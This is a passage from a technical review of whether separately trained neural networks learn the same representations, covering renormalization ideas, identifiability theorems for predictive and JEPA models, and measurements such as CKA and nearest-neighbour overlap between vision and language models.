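Coarse-graining here means removing the unlearnable modes, hardest first, and tracking the effect on the rest. Finite width, or a different measure of error, makes the modes interact, and this interaction grows as modes are removed. With more data, there are fewer unlearnable modes to remove, so the interaction grows less. Two networks that differ in the strength of this interaction therefore behave more alike as their datasets grow, and both approach the behavior of the infinitely wide network.

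The universality is in the learning curve, which shows how error falls with more data. The curve can approach its universal form very slowly. In one of the paper's examples, the main part of the error falls with the amount of data P as P^(−1/6), and the slowest correction as P^(−1/3). Halving the correction relative to the main part therefore takes 64 times as much data. Peraza Coppola and colleagues acknowledge that the corrections may be significant at any realistic dataset size.

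The theory has practical uses. In a simulation, it was used to retune a system with 500 examples so that its errors on the modes it shared with a 1,000-example system contributed the same loss per example. But the theory does not show that architecture stops mattering entirely, because the architecture and the data together determine how quickly the strengths of the modes fall, and so how quickly the error falls.

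The limit is also a poor model of shared concepts. An infinitely wide network of this kind compares inputs using a measure of similarity that its architecture fixes before training, and it does not need to learn new internal features. In this theory, feature learning enters through the corrections, which fade as networks approach the limit. Networks could therefore have increasingly similar learning curves without learning any of the same concepts.

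### Interpretability at several scales

Greenspan and colleagues propose using renormalization to help people inspect networks, without claiming that networks are renormalizable in the physicist's strict sense. They distinguish the coarse-graining that happens inside a network (implicit renormalization) from the coarse-graining a researcher applies afterwards (explicit renormalization).

Their clearest example of the implicit kind is a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. Added noise hides textures and edges first and the overall composition last, so the noise level acts as a scale. An example of the explicit kind is a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. With a small set of features, it may find one for "scientist", which can split into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer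 when the set is larger.

For safety, Greenspan and colleagues set a research goal they call separation of scales, a guarantee that fine details can be ignored at a chosen level of description. An engineer can rely on a pressure gauge because no ordinary rearrangement of the gas molecules will make the tank explode. Someone checking an AI system would like similar assurance, but if one unusual string in a prompt can switch a model from helpful to harmful behaviour, a coarse description that leaves out the string is unsafe to rely on, however accurate it is on average. Greenspan and colleagues present diagnostics as a more modest alternative to such guarantees.

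Networks have no given notion of locality, which is a major difficulty. In a two-dimensional Ising magnet, a two-by-two block of spins interacts directly with four neighbouring blocks, and so does a four-by-four block. If someone scrambled the spins' positions before grouping them, a block of four could interact with 16 other blocks and a block of 16 with 64, so the description would get more complicated with each round of grouping.

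In a network, "nearby" could refer to neighbouring pixels or words, to links in the structure of the data, or to similar patterns of internal activity. Greenspan and colleagues warn that a poor choice could produce cryptic descriptions. They suggest that one clue to a good choice is a measure of interaction that follows a power law, as correlations do in a critical magnet. Peraza Coppola and colleagues met this problem when they used a mode's rank as its scale, because the interaction connects modes of widely different ranks. Partly for this reason, no single exponent describes how the interaction grows, and they could give only a range, which they call a scaling interval.

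Greenspan and colleagues do not expect there to be a single correct way to coarse-grain even one network, since depth, noise level and context length may each give a useful scale. This makes convergence harder to test, because two researchers could coarse-grain the same network differently and find different concepts in it.

### From shared statistics to shared concepts

If two networks share concepts in the relevant sense, we should be able to calculate the coarse variables of one from those of the other. The Ising experiments come closest to testing this, because physicists already know which variables matter. They give some support to the claim that different learners find the same summaries, at least when the data have a clear spatial structure. Mehta and Schwab caution that physicists usually apply renormalization to systems with many symmetries, whereas much of the data in deep learning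 has limited structure.

The autoencoder experiment could have been a more direct test. For each dataset, Orientale Caputo and colleagues trained six networks from different random starting weights, but they reported the average distance from the theoretical distribution, not whether the six networks had learned the same features. Two of the networks could be equally close to that distribution even if a unit in one tracked the slant of the handwriting and the matching unit in the other tracked its thickness.

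## Theorems on when training fixes a representation

Whether two networks trained on the same data must learn the same features is a question about identifiability. A model is identifiable if the data and the training objective determine its latent variables, up to a stated set of harmless changes such as rotation. Many latent-variable models are not identifiable, even with unlimited data.

### The rotation problem

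Suppose two independent quantities, u and v, determine everything in a set of face images. For example, u sets the width of the face and v sets its age. Each has a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(u² + v²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotating the (u, v) plane by any angle therefore leaves the distribution unchanged. A rotation of 45 degrees gives (u + v)/√2 and (v − u)/√2, which are also independent standard normal variables.

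One learner can therefore track width and age while another tracks two mixtures of them. Both can fit the images equally well, because the second learner's model can undo the rotation before it produces a face.

If the data were linear mixtures of the latents, this would be a problem only for normal distributions. With nonlinear mixtures, it is a problem for almost any distribution. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) describes a 1952 construction by Darmois that extracts independent latents from almost any data. For example, suppose the data are people's heights and weights. One latent is a person's height percentile, and the other is their weight percentile among people of the same height. These two numbers are independent, and together they determine height and weight. Starting from weight instead gives a different pair with the same properties, and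 the data give no basis for choosing between the two pairs.

Assuming another distribution for the latents does not help. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) gives a general recipe for scrambling them by stretching each latent until it is normally distributed, rotating the latents together, and then undoing the stretching.

Extra structure in the data can restore identifiability. Suppose a second set of images has the same spread of ages, but the variance of width is 4 instead of 1. Width and age are still independent in this set, but the two 45-degree mixtures have a correlation of 0.6. A learner that knows which set each image came from, and looks for latents that are independent in both, can rule out the mixtures. Time stamps, class labels and pairs of related observations can also provide this kind of structure.

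### Linear identifiability

Many predictive networks share the same final step. The network turns an input x, such as the text so far, into a vector f(x) with M entries. It also has a vector g(y) for each possible output y, such as a token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It gives y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). GPT-2, GPT-3, BERT and ordinary image classifiers all work this way, as do many contrastive models, which learn by picking out an input's true match from a set of decoys.

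Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two such models give the same probabilities for every input, then f′(x) = A·f(x), where A is an invertible matrix that is the same for all inputs. The proof is short:

1. Since the probabilities match, so does the ratio between the probabilities of any two outputs, y₁ and y₂.
2. Taking logarithms removes the exponentials and gives (g′(y₁) − g′(y₂))·f′(x) = (g(y₁) − g(y₂))·f(x).
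3. M equations of this kind, from M pairs of outputs, form a linear system that one can solve for f′(x).

The last step assumes that the M differences between output vectors point in M independent directions in both models. This diversity condition requires at least M + 1 possible outputs. GPT-2 meets this minimum, with about 50,000 tokens and vectors of roughly a thousand entries. A classifier with ten classes and 512-entry vectors does not, because its probabilities constrain only nine directions and leave the other 503 free.

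If a weighted sum of one model's entries gives the sentiment of a sentence, some weighted sum of the other model's entries gives it too. But the matrix A can stretch one direction a hundredfold, so the sentences with the most similar representations in one model may not be the most similar in the other. A can also rotate and mix the entries, so the models' individual units need not match.

The theorem covers only the last layer. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends the idea to earlier layers. It shows that these layers are nearly identifiable up to a rigid transformation (one that preserves distances) if the layers after them meet a mild condition.

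### When predictions are only nearly equal

Two trained networks never give exactly the same probabilities. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that a small Kullback–Leibler divergence between two networks' probabilities does not guarantee that their representations are similar. This is a serious limitation because standard training reduces that kind of error.

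In the construction, each class has its own cluster of inputs, and the second model rearranges the clusters. Lengthening the output vectors makes both models more confident without moving the clusters. In a simulation, the divergence between the two models fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the vectors grew, but a similarity score that equals 1 for linearly related representations never rose above 0.001.

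The reason is that a confident model gives almost no probability to the wrong answers. If two models are both 99.99% sure that a picture shows a truck, the divergence between them stays small even if one ranks "ship" second and the other ranks "horse" second. But the proof of linear identifiability uses the logarithms of all the probabilities, including the tiny ones.

Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar in two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. The "truck" cluster lay between "automobile" and "ship" in one classifier, and between "automobile" and "horse" in the other. Their test losses were almost the same (1.19 and 1.18), but the divergence between their predictions was about 1.1. The experiment therefore shows that equally good networks can arrange their clusters differently, but it doesn't show that networks with nearly identical predictions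 can.

They also proved a positive result for a stricter distance based on log-probabilities. If two models are within ε of each other, their dissimilarity is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of entries in each vector and a dissimilarity of 1 means no similarity. With 1,000-entry vectors, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.0005, and the image classifiers were much further apart than that. In a toy classification task, wider networks came closer together on both measures.

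In distillation, a "student" network learns to copy the outputs of a "teacher". *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) found that a student can match the teacher's probabilities closely and still lose human concepts that a weighted sum of the teacher's activations could recover. Matching the raw scores used to compute the probabilities preserved these concepts better.

### Learning from which events occur together

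Linear identifiability applies to models with the same inputs and outputs, so it cannot explain why a vision network and a language network should agree. Huh and colleagues gave an argument that covers this case when they proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis.

One result assumes a world made up of discrete events. A contrastive learner has to tell pairs of events that happened close together in time from pairs drawn at random. The best score for a pair (a, b) is its pointwise mutual information, log[P(a,b)/(P(a)P(b))], plus a constant. For example, if lightning and thunder each occur in 1% of time windows and occur together in 0.5%, they coincide 50 times as often as they would by chance. Their pointwise mutual information is therefore ln 50, or about 3.9, compared with 0 for unrelated events.

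The learner gives each event a vector, and training pushes the dot product of two vectors towards this score. Under mild conditions, the learner can match the scores exactly. If every modality records events without loss, camera images and written descriptions are different labels for the same events, so the scores are the same for both. Vectors with the same dot products can differ only by a rotation or reflection, so a learner trained on the images and one trained on the descriptions end up with the same representation, apart from the constant.

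The argument fails when a modality loses information. Suppose red balls appear near dogs four times as often as chance would predict, and blue balls only as often as chance. A learner with colour images gives red balls a score of ln 4 and blue balls a score of 0. A learner whose text says only "ball" can't distinguish the colours, so if they are equally common, it gives all balls a score of ln 2.5. More training would not remove this difference. For such cases, Huh and colleagues suggest the weaker claim that the information two modalities share limits how far their representations can align.

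### LeJEPA and Gaussian latents

More recent theorems concern joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs. A JEPA trains on pairs of related observations, such as two frames of a video, and learns to give both members of a pair similar vectors. Giving every input the same vector would meet this goal but be useless, so the training loss also needs a term that prevents this collapse. In a version called LeJEPA, the term pushes the vectors towards a standard normal distribution in every direction.

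Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, consider a world with N independent standard normal latents z. An unknown nonlinear process turns them into observations. From one member of a pair to the other, the latents change by

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²)·η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ is the correlation between the two. Klindt and colleagues prove that if a network's N outputs have a standard normal distribution and the paired vectors are as close as possible, the outputs must be a rotation or reflection of the true latents.

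The proof splits each output into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher-degree parts. A part of degree d has correlation ρ^d between the two members of a pair. With ρ = 0.9, the linear, quadratic and cubic parts have correlations of 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Any nonlinear distortion therefore pushes paired vectors apart. The pairs are essential because some nonlinear maps keep the distribution normal, such as a spiral that rotates each point by an angle depending on its distance from the centre.

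Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse, that among worlds with independent latents, additive noise and a distribution that stays the same over time, only Gaussian worlds guarantee linear recovery. In simulations that met the assumptions, a linear map from the network's outputs explained over 99.9% of the variance of up to 2,048 latents. With images of a two-jointed robot arm, it explained 95% when the researchers drew the joint angles from a normal distribution, but never more than 50% when the images came from the arm's movements under a trained controller.

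Those movements broke several assumptions at once, including that all latents change at the same speed, which is rarely true in practice. Suppose a slow latent has ρ = 0.99 and a fast one has ρ = 0.97. The square of the slow latent then has a correlation of 0.98, which is higher than the fast latent's. If a network's two outputs only have to be uncorrelated and have equal variance, the optimal solution encodes the slow latent and its square, and leaves out the fast latent.

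The theorem also assumes that the network has as many outputs as the world has latents. In experiments with fewer outputs, the network kept some combinations of latents nearly intact and dropped others. Nobody knows what determines which combinations it keeps, so two such networks could keep different ones.

### The Platonic Representation Theorem

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, extend this approach to separate networks that observe the world through different modalities. Their Platonic Representation Theorem has three main premises:

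1. The world has a finite number of states, and each modality shows every state without loss.
2. The training pairs link the same states, equally often, in every modality.
3. The best solution to the training problem is unique up to rotation.

Under these premises, all the networks learn the same representation, up to one rotation each. The proof is short. A lossless modality only relabels the states, so every network is solving the same problem, and by the third premise that problem has only one solution.

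Most of the difficulty is therefore in the third premise. Balestriero and LeCun prove it for JEPAs that minimize squared distance and keep their outputs uncorrelated and with equal variance. The training pairs define a graph in which states that are often paired have strong links. A network with k outputs learns the k smoothest patterns over this graph, which are its leading eigenvectors after the constant one. The solution is unique up to rotation if there is a gap δ between the k-th eigenvalue and the next.

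When the pairs differ between modalities, the typical distance between matching vectors after the best rotation is at most (2√2/δ)·‖K₁ − K₂‖, where K₁ and K₂ are the normalized link matrices of the two graphs. If δ is 0.1 and the matrices differ by 0.01, the distance is at most 0.28. In 300 simulated worlds, the actual distance was never more than 18% of the bound.

According to Balestriero and LeCun, good pairs are two observations that have only the scene in common, such as two photographs of it or two people's captions. Bad pairs are two altered copies of one observation, such as two crops of a photograph, which also share its lighting and viewpoint. A network trained on bad pairs may use some of its outputs to store these details, and no rotation can match those outputs to anything in a caption.

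Balestriero and LeCun argue that next-token prediction also amounts to training on bad pairs. The loss for a context vector h and a correct token with vector w is −h·w + log Σ exp(h·wᵥ), where the sum runs over all tokens v. The first term pulls the context and its continuation together, and the second prevents collapse. The pairs are bad because a text and its continuation share an author, a style and a vocabulary as well as a subject. This would explain why language models need so much data to align with vision models. The theorems do not strictly cover next-token prediction, so they treat this as a prediction to test.

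### Testing the prediction

They trained text networks of the same design on captions of 29,000 photographs, five per photograph. They then fitted one rotation between each text network and DINOv2, a vision network, and searched for each photograph's caption among 1,000. The right caption came first for 24.6% of the photographs with good pairs, 13.3% with bad pairs, and 11.8% with next-token prediction.

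They also trained networks with 109 million parameters on texts about 940 million web images. The score below is the share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that the text network and DINOv2 have in common, where chance is about 0.01:

| Text network | Score |
|---|---|
| 109M parameters, good pairs | 0.184 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.154 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.151 |
| 109M parameters, next-token prediction on the same texts | 0.111 |
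| 109M parameters, bad pairs from the same texts | 0.088 |

With good pairs, a network of this size had reached 0.109 after 21.6 million training samples. Next-token prediction scored 0.111 after 900 million, the basis for the headline figure of 42 times fewer samples. That figure is rough because Balestriero and LeCun did not evaluate earlier versions of the next-token network, which might have reached the same level sooner. Each good-pair sample also contained three texts, so training with good pairs used only 14 times fewer tokens.

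The comparison with large language models needs more caution because an image-captioning system wrote two of the three texts for each image, and its vision component had learned from images paired with text. In a smaller test without a captioning system, the good-pair score fell from 0.107 to 0.060. The two large models also date from 2024, so we can infer little from the result about the best current ones. The comparison between kinds of pairs is stronger evidence, since those networks read identical texts.

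A video experiment gives more direct support to the idea that networks agree when their training pairs agree. Image networks trained on different frames of a clip aligned better with text networks trained on different captions of the same clip. But DINOv2, which is trained on pairs of crops, agreed more with an image network trained on crops (0.144) than with one trained on frames (0.132).

Another test supports the prediction that the networks differ specifically by a rotation. Balestriero and LeCun built a captioning system by mapping DINOv2's vectors into a text network's space. An unrestricted linear map did slightly better than a rotation on the dataset used to fit both (0.531 against 0.504 on a standard caption score), but clearly worse on a new dataset (0.635 against 0.802).

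### Gaps between the theorem and the experiments

Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that none of their experiments meets the theorem's premises exactly. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (Li, 2026) describes a deeper problem. If both members of every pair show exactly the same state, the graph has no links between different states. Any function of the state then gives paired observations identical vectors, so all such functions score equally well on the training objective. With enough states, two networks could both be optimal and have completely unrelated representations.

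The theorem avoids this problem if some pairs link different but related states, which its formal statement allows. Captions can provide such links only because they leave information out. For example, "a dog runs on the beach" fits many photographs. But this missing information violates the theorem's first premise, so the theorem does not fully explain the experiments, though they are still good evidence that the choice of pairs affects alignment.

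The experiments also used LeJEPA's Gaussian term, for which Balestriero and LeCun assume without proof that the optimum is unique. Xu (2026) gives counterexamples in *Good Views Are Not Enough*. Suppose there are two scenes with two descriptions each. If a network with one output ignores wording, it produces only two values, which resemble a bell curve much less than four values can. Xu proves that, for a particular objective of this kind, every optimal network gives different values to the two descriptions of at least one scene. Swapping those two values gives another optimal network that is not a rotation or reflection of the original. The counterexamples use small artificial worlds, and it is unclear how much the effect matters in large networks.

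Xu also shows that alignment can conflict with prediction. In a task where the next token depended on both the scene and the wording, a JEPA aligned better with the scene than a next-token network did, but its vectors were worse for predicting the token. A learner that needs to predict wording benefits from keeping details that reduce its alignment with vision.

### Which learners the theorems cover

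The theorem on natural latents left open whether translating between two learners is computationally feasible. For the learners covered here, the translation is a matrix or a rotation, which is easy to compute. Balestriero and LeCun show that k matched examples in general position are enough to find a rotation between k-entry vectors. These results are the best theoretical support so far for the claim that learners find a short summary when one exists, and they also support the claim that learners encode it in similar ways.

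But the theorems support convergence only for learners that reach the best possible value of a suitable objective. They do not show that ordinary training reaches that value from limited data. For language models, they apply only to models that assign the same probabilities to the same tokens. For JEPAs, they require the learners to have matching training pairs. In the caption experiments, people decided which texts described the same scene, so some of the agreement comes from a shared human choice rather than from the world. None of the theorems covers brains, whose training objective is unknown.

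Agreement up to rotation also leaves the original problem with u and v unsolved. One network can still have a direction for width and another for age, while a third has only mixtures of the two. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* shows that independent component analysis, a standard method for separating mixed signals, can often find the individual directions. *DSReg* (2026) aims to recover them during training. But independent component analysis works only if at most one of the latents is Gaussian, and the LeJEPA theorem holds only if all of them are, so when the theorem applies exactly, independent component analysis cannot tell width and age from their mixtures.

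## Measurements of similarity between trained networks

The theorems about training predict a precise relation between two networks, such as a rotation, but only under conditions that real training rarely meets exactly. Researchers have also measured the similarity of trained networks directly. Most of these measurements concern the claim that different learners encode information in similar ways.

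### Comparing networks with different neurons

Two networks can have different numbers of neurons, and the seventeenth neuron in one doesn't correspond to the seventeenth in the other. Researchers therefore usually give both networks the same items and compare how each network relates the items to one another. If each network gives similar vectors to a dog and a wolf, and very different vectors to a dog and a bus, the networks match on those relations, whatever their individual neurons do. To compare a vision network with a language network, researchers give the vision network a photograph and the language network its caption.

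Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, one subtracts the average vector from every item's vector and then takes the dot product of every pair of items. This gives two tables of similarities, K and L, and

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where the sums run over all pairs of items. The score is 1 if the tables are proportional, and 0 if no neuron in one network is correlated with any neuron in the other.

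CKA ignores rotations, reflections, the order of the neurons and the overall scale, but not stretching along particular directions. The linear identifiability theorem allows the representations of two language models to differ by any invertible matrix, so two models that satisfy it exactly can have a CKA well below 1. Kornblith and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a measure that ignored all invertible matrices would give the same score to every network with at least as many independent neurons as there are items. Such a measure would also discard the directions of greatest variation, which they found to be similar in networks with different random starting weights.

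CKA mostly reflects the broadest distinctions a network makes, because large entries dominate the sums. It also counts comparisons that may not matter much, such as Huh and colleagues' example of how similar an orange is to Bill Gates.

### Nearest-neighbour overlap

Huh and colleagues preferred a measure called mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each item, it compares the lists of the k nearest neighbours in the two networks and finds the fraction that the lists share. The score is the average of this fraction over all items.

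For example, suppose two networks each place five items on a line, and k is 2:

| Item | Position in A | Position in B | Nearest two in A | Nearest two in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 6 | dog, wolf | dog, wolf | 2 of 2 |
| Dog | 1 | 5 | cat, wolf | cat, car | 1 of 2 |
| Wolf | 3 | 9 | dog, cat | cat, dog | 2 of 2 |
| Car | 10 | 2 | bus, wolf | bus, dog | 1 of 2 |
| Bus | 12 | 0 | car, wolf | car, dog | 1 of 2 |

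The lists share seven of ten neighbours, so the overlap is 0.7. CKA for the same positions is 0.67. If the car were at 100 and the bus at 102 in network A, the lists and the overlap would stay the same, but CKA would rise to 0.78. The overlap doesn't measure distances, the order of neighbours within a list, or anything beyond the k-th neighbour.

### What chance alone gives

An overlap of 0.7 is only 0.2 above chance here. Each item has four possible neighbours, so two random lists of two would share one neighbour on average, for a score of 0.5. With n items and k neighbours in each list, the chance score is k/(n − 1), which is just under 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 items.

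*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that the chance score for CKA depends on the width of the networks. With a limited number of items, unrelated neurons are always slightly correlated by accident, and wide networks have more pairs of neurons that can be. For pure noise with n items and d neurons in each network, CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, that is 0.11 for 128 neurons and 0.8 for 4,096. Trained networks have lower chance scores because they concentrate their variation in fewer directions than noise does, but their scores still tend to rise with width.

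Depth inflates scores too. Researchers seldom know which layers correspond, so they commonly compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 24 layers each have 576 pairs to compare, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304, so deeper networks are more likely to produce a high score by chance. Bigger networks are usually wider and deeper, so uncorrected scores can rise with size even if the networks have nothing in common.

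### Early comparisons

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Their accuracies ranged from 58.6% to 58.9%. They then paired each unit in one network with the unit in another whose activity correlated most strongly with its own. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. Many features had a near-perfect counterpart in the other network, but some rarer ones had none.

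The matches got worse when each unit needed its own partner. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units to represent faces where another uses five, which would leave one unit without a counterpart. They also found groups of units that covered the same subspace in two networks but divided it along different directions, as one would expect from the rotation problem.

In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to match up the layers of networks with different starting weights and widths, which earlier measures had failed to do. Wider networks were more similar to one another. Networks trained on different datasets had similar early layers, but their later layers, where one would expect to find high-level concepts, were not similar.

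### Vision and language in 2024

Huh and colleagues tested much more varied networks. They first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places and grouped them by how many of 19 visual tasks they did well on. Models that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to each other. But 61 of the 78 were convolutional networks, many of them trained on different artificial image sets, so the weaker models may also have been trained on less similar data.

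The cross-modal test used 1,024 Wikipedia images with their captions. The researchers took language models of various sizes from three families and averaged each model's vectors over the words of a caption. They compared these with vision models' vectors for the images by measuring how much the ten nearest neighbours of each image-caption pair overlapped, and used the score from the best-matching pair of layers. Similarity to the vision models rose roughly linearly with a language model's ability to predict text. More detailed captions also raised the scores.

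The highest score was 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, which means that an image and its caption shared an average of 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference between the models.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also reports a test using only colour. It compares a record of which colours appeared within four pixels of each other in small photographs with a language model's vectors for sentences about 20 colour words. Both gave roughly the same arrangement of colours.

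The cross-modal result depended on the measure from the start. Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind. Their argument for switching measures was reasonable, since a high CKA score requires agreement about unrelated items. But a trend that is clear in one measure and weak in another needs an explanation, and several groups looked for one in 2026.

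### Correcting the scores for chance

Gröger and colleagues estimated the chance score of each comparison by breaking the link between images and captions. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Shuffle the captions so that each image has a random caption, and repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers.
2. Do this many times, and find the score τ that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed.
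3. Replace the real score s with (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or with 0 if s is below τ.

For example, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if τ is 0.5, but 0.56 if τ is 0.1.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 images as Huh and colleagues. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the score was correlated with the language model's ability:

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
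|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (mismatch after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKA restricted to nearest neighbours | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

The measures that use all pairs of items lost most of their trend, but those based on nearest neighbours did not. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no agreement after correction. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart those items are, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. A smaller comparison of video and language models showed the same pattern.

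The correction shows that the raw CKA trend was poor evidence, because much of it came from the sizes of the models. It does not prove that the wider arrangement fails to converge, since a correlation of 0.45 is weaker than 0.86 but not zero.

### The same test with millions of images

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1% of the collection. If the collection has only a few pictures of vehicles, a vision model and a language model may pick the same ones because there is nothing closer. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) therefore kept the 1,024 original images as queries but looked for their neighbours in much larger collections. With a million images, the nearest neighbours were much better matches. In the vision model DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between an image and its closest neighbour rose from 0.80 to 0.91.

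Agreement between vision and language fell sharply as the set of images grew. With ten neighbours, the overlap between DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 among 1,024 images to 0.008 among 15 million. With one neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. These scores are still thousands of times higher than chance, but an overlap of 0.008 means that the models share fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. In one of the paper's examples, the vision model's nearest neighbour is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car.

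In the same large collections, control pairs of two vision models or two language models kept overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62, so the fall in cross-modal overlap is not a general effect of enlarging the collection. Cross-modal agreement stayed stable when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection's size. The vision and language models continued to agree about broad kinds of thing but not about the closest matches within them.

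This changes the meaning of Gröger and colleagues' result. They called nearest-neighbour agreement "local", but in a collection of 15 million images, the nearest 1% is 150,000. Koepke and colleagues argue that the agreement that remained after the correction had always been coarse. The same applies to Balestriero and LeCun's scores for their text networks, where chance was also about 0.01.

The link between agreement and ability also depends on the number of neighbours compared. Among a million images, better language models agreed more with DINOv2 on the nearest 1% of neighbours, but not on the ten nearest.

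Koepke and colleagues also varied the captions. Datasets normally pair each image with one caption, though many would fit. When they added up to 11 generated captions per image, or 12 generated images per caption, the overlap fell, even when they counted any caption of the right image as a match. They treat this as a flaw in the measure, because adding equally good descriptions doesn't make the networks less alike.

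### Coarse and fine agreement on ImageNet

To see what the models do share, Koepke and colleagues had an AI system write captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 image classes. They used CKA and a stricter measure, representational similarity analysis (RSA), which is the rank correlation between two networks' distances for all pairs of items. They compared vision–language scores with the scores between two good vision models, which serve as a practical ceiling.

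Vision and language models reached 83–92% of this ceiling on CKA, but only 51–58% on RSA. Longer captions helped only up to about 100–250 words, so missing detail in the captions does not seem to explain the whole gap. RSA was 0.75 with only the three main directions of variation in each network, and 0.55 with all directions. Adding the remaining directions made each truncated network more like its own full version, so they weren't noise.

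Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model agree on coarse structure and organize fine structure differently. Some of their results fit this conclusion less well. Within single ImageNet classes, where only fine distinctions remain, RSA reached 77–85% of the ceiling. Between the averages of whole classes, it was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 measured for the least similar pair of vision models. Relative to the ceiling, fine agreement was about as high as coarse agreement, and agreement on the ordering of all pairs together was lowest. The fall in nearest-neighbour overlap is clearer evidence of a difference in fine structure.

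### Whether newer models continue the trend

The original trend implies that newer language models should agree more with vision models. Koepke and colleagues tested this with 55 language models on the original 1,024 images. They fitted a line to the models from the 2024 study and used it to predict the agreement scores of stronger models. When they measured ability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line predicted agreement less accurately than guessing the newer models' average score, because agreement had levelled off. When they measured ability by text prediction or a test of common sense, the trend partly continued.

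*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) suggests that poor captions are part of the reason. It compares 21 language models with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, on several sets of 1,024 captioned images. The correlation between agreement and scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, was 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions and 0.26 for short machine-written ones. It was 0.66 for detailed captions written by people, and still 0.59 after a language model cut those captions to a tenth of their length. Clean, visually informative captions therefore seem to matter more than long ones.

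The two studies conflict less than they appear to. A correlation across older and newer models can stay positive even if the newest ones have levelled off, and the more favourable study used only small collections, which test coarse agreement. The kind of ability tested also matters, since with the detailed captions, agreement correlated strongly with scores on science questions (0.73) but not significantly with scores on mathematical word problems. The difference makes sense if what the networks share is knowledge of what things are like.

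In the same study, separately trained vision and language models had overlaps above 0.3 on two sets of human-written captions. This was higher than the overlap between the image and text halves of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, but a newer model of that kind scored higher than both. Two models of the same modality reached about 0.5. About 100 directions captured most of the agreement between vision and language models, although the language models' vectors have 1,536 to 5,120 entries.

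### Neighbours or distances

Gröger and colleagues compared a nearest-neighbour measure, which is local and ignores distances, with CKA, which covers the whole collection and depends on distances. Their result could therefore come from the difference in scale or from the difference in how the measures treat distance. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two explanations.

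They needed a measure that covered the whole collection but ignored distances, so they used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every item. The score is the fraction of links that two networks' trees share. In the five-item example, network A's tree links cat–dog, dog–wolf, wolf–car and car–bus, and network B's links bus–car, car–dog, dog–cat and cat–wolf. The trees share two of their four links, for a score of 0.5. The score expected by chance is 2/n for n items, or 0.4 here.

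For all 204 pairs of models, the corrected tree overlap was above chance, and it generally rose with model size, much as nearest-neighbour overlap did. You et al. then rescaled each network's distances and gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed between the networks. Both measures kept about 85% of their value with a lenient setting, 35–39% with a setting that cuts a link's weight by about 60% for a 10% difference in length, and less than 6% with a setting ten times stricter.

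Some fall in the scores was inevitable, as You and colleagues note, because a stricter rule lowers any score unless the lengths match exactly. The advantage of larger models also faded as the rule became stricter, which is more informative. This happened for both nearest neighbours and trees, and again in a test with 143 pairs of video and language models. They conclude that networks converge on which items are related, at both small and large scales, but much less on the distances between them.

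The evidence is fairly good for distances but weaker for large scales. The minimum spanning tree always includes each item's link to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. Tree overlap is therefore partly another measure of nearest neighbours, which may be why the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.97. The study by You and colleagues also used the original 1,024 images, so it does not test the objection that agreement falls in larger collections.

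### Networks that predict the effects of actions

A world model predicts what will happen next, often given an action. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models become more alike as they learn. They used five simulated tasks, including moving through a maze, pushing an object and handling a rope. In each model, a fixed vision network turned images into vectors, and a predictor learned to forecast the next vectors from the recent ones and the actions. The models used different vision networks but the same basic predictor design.

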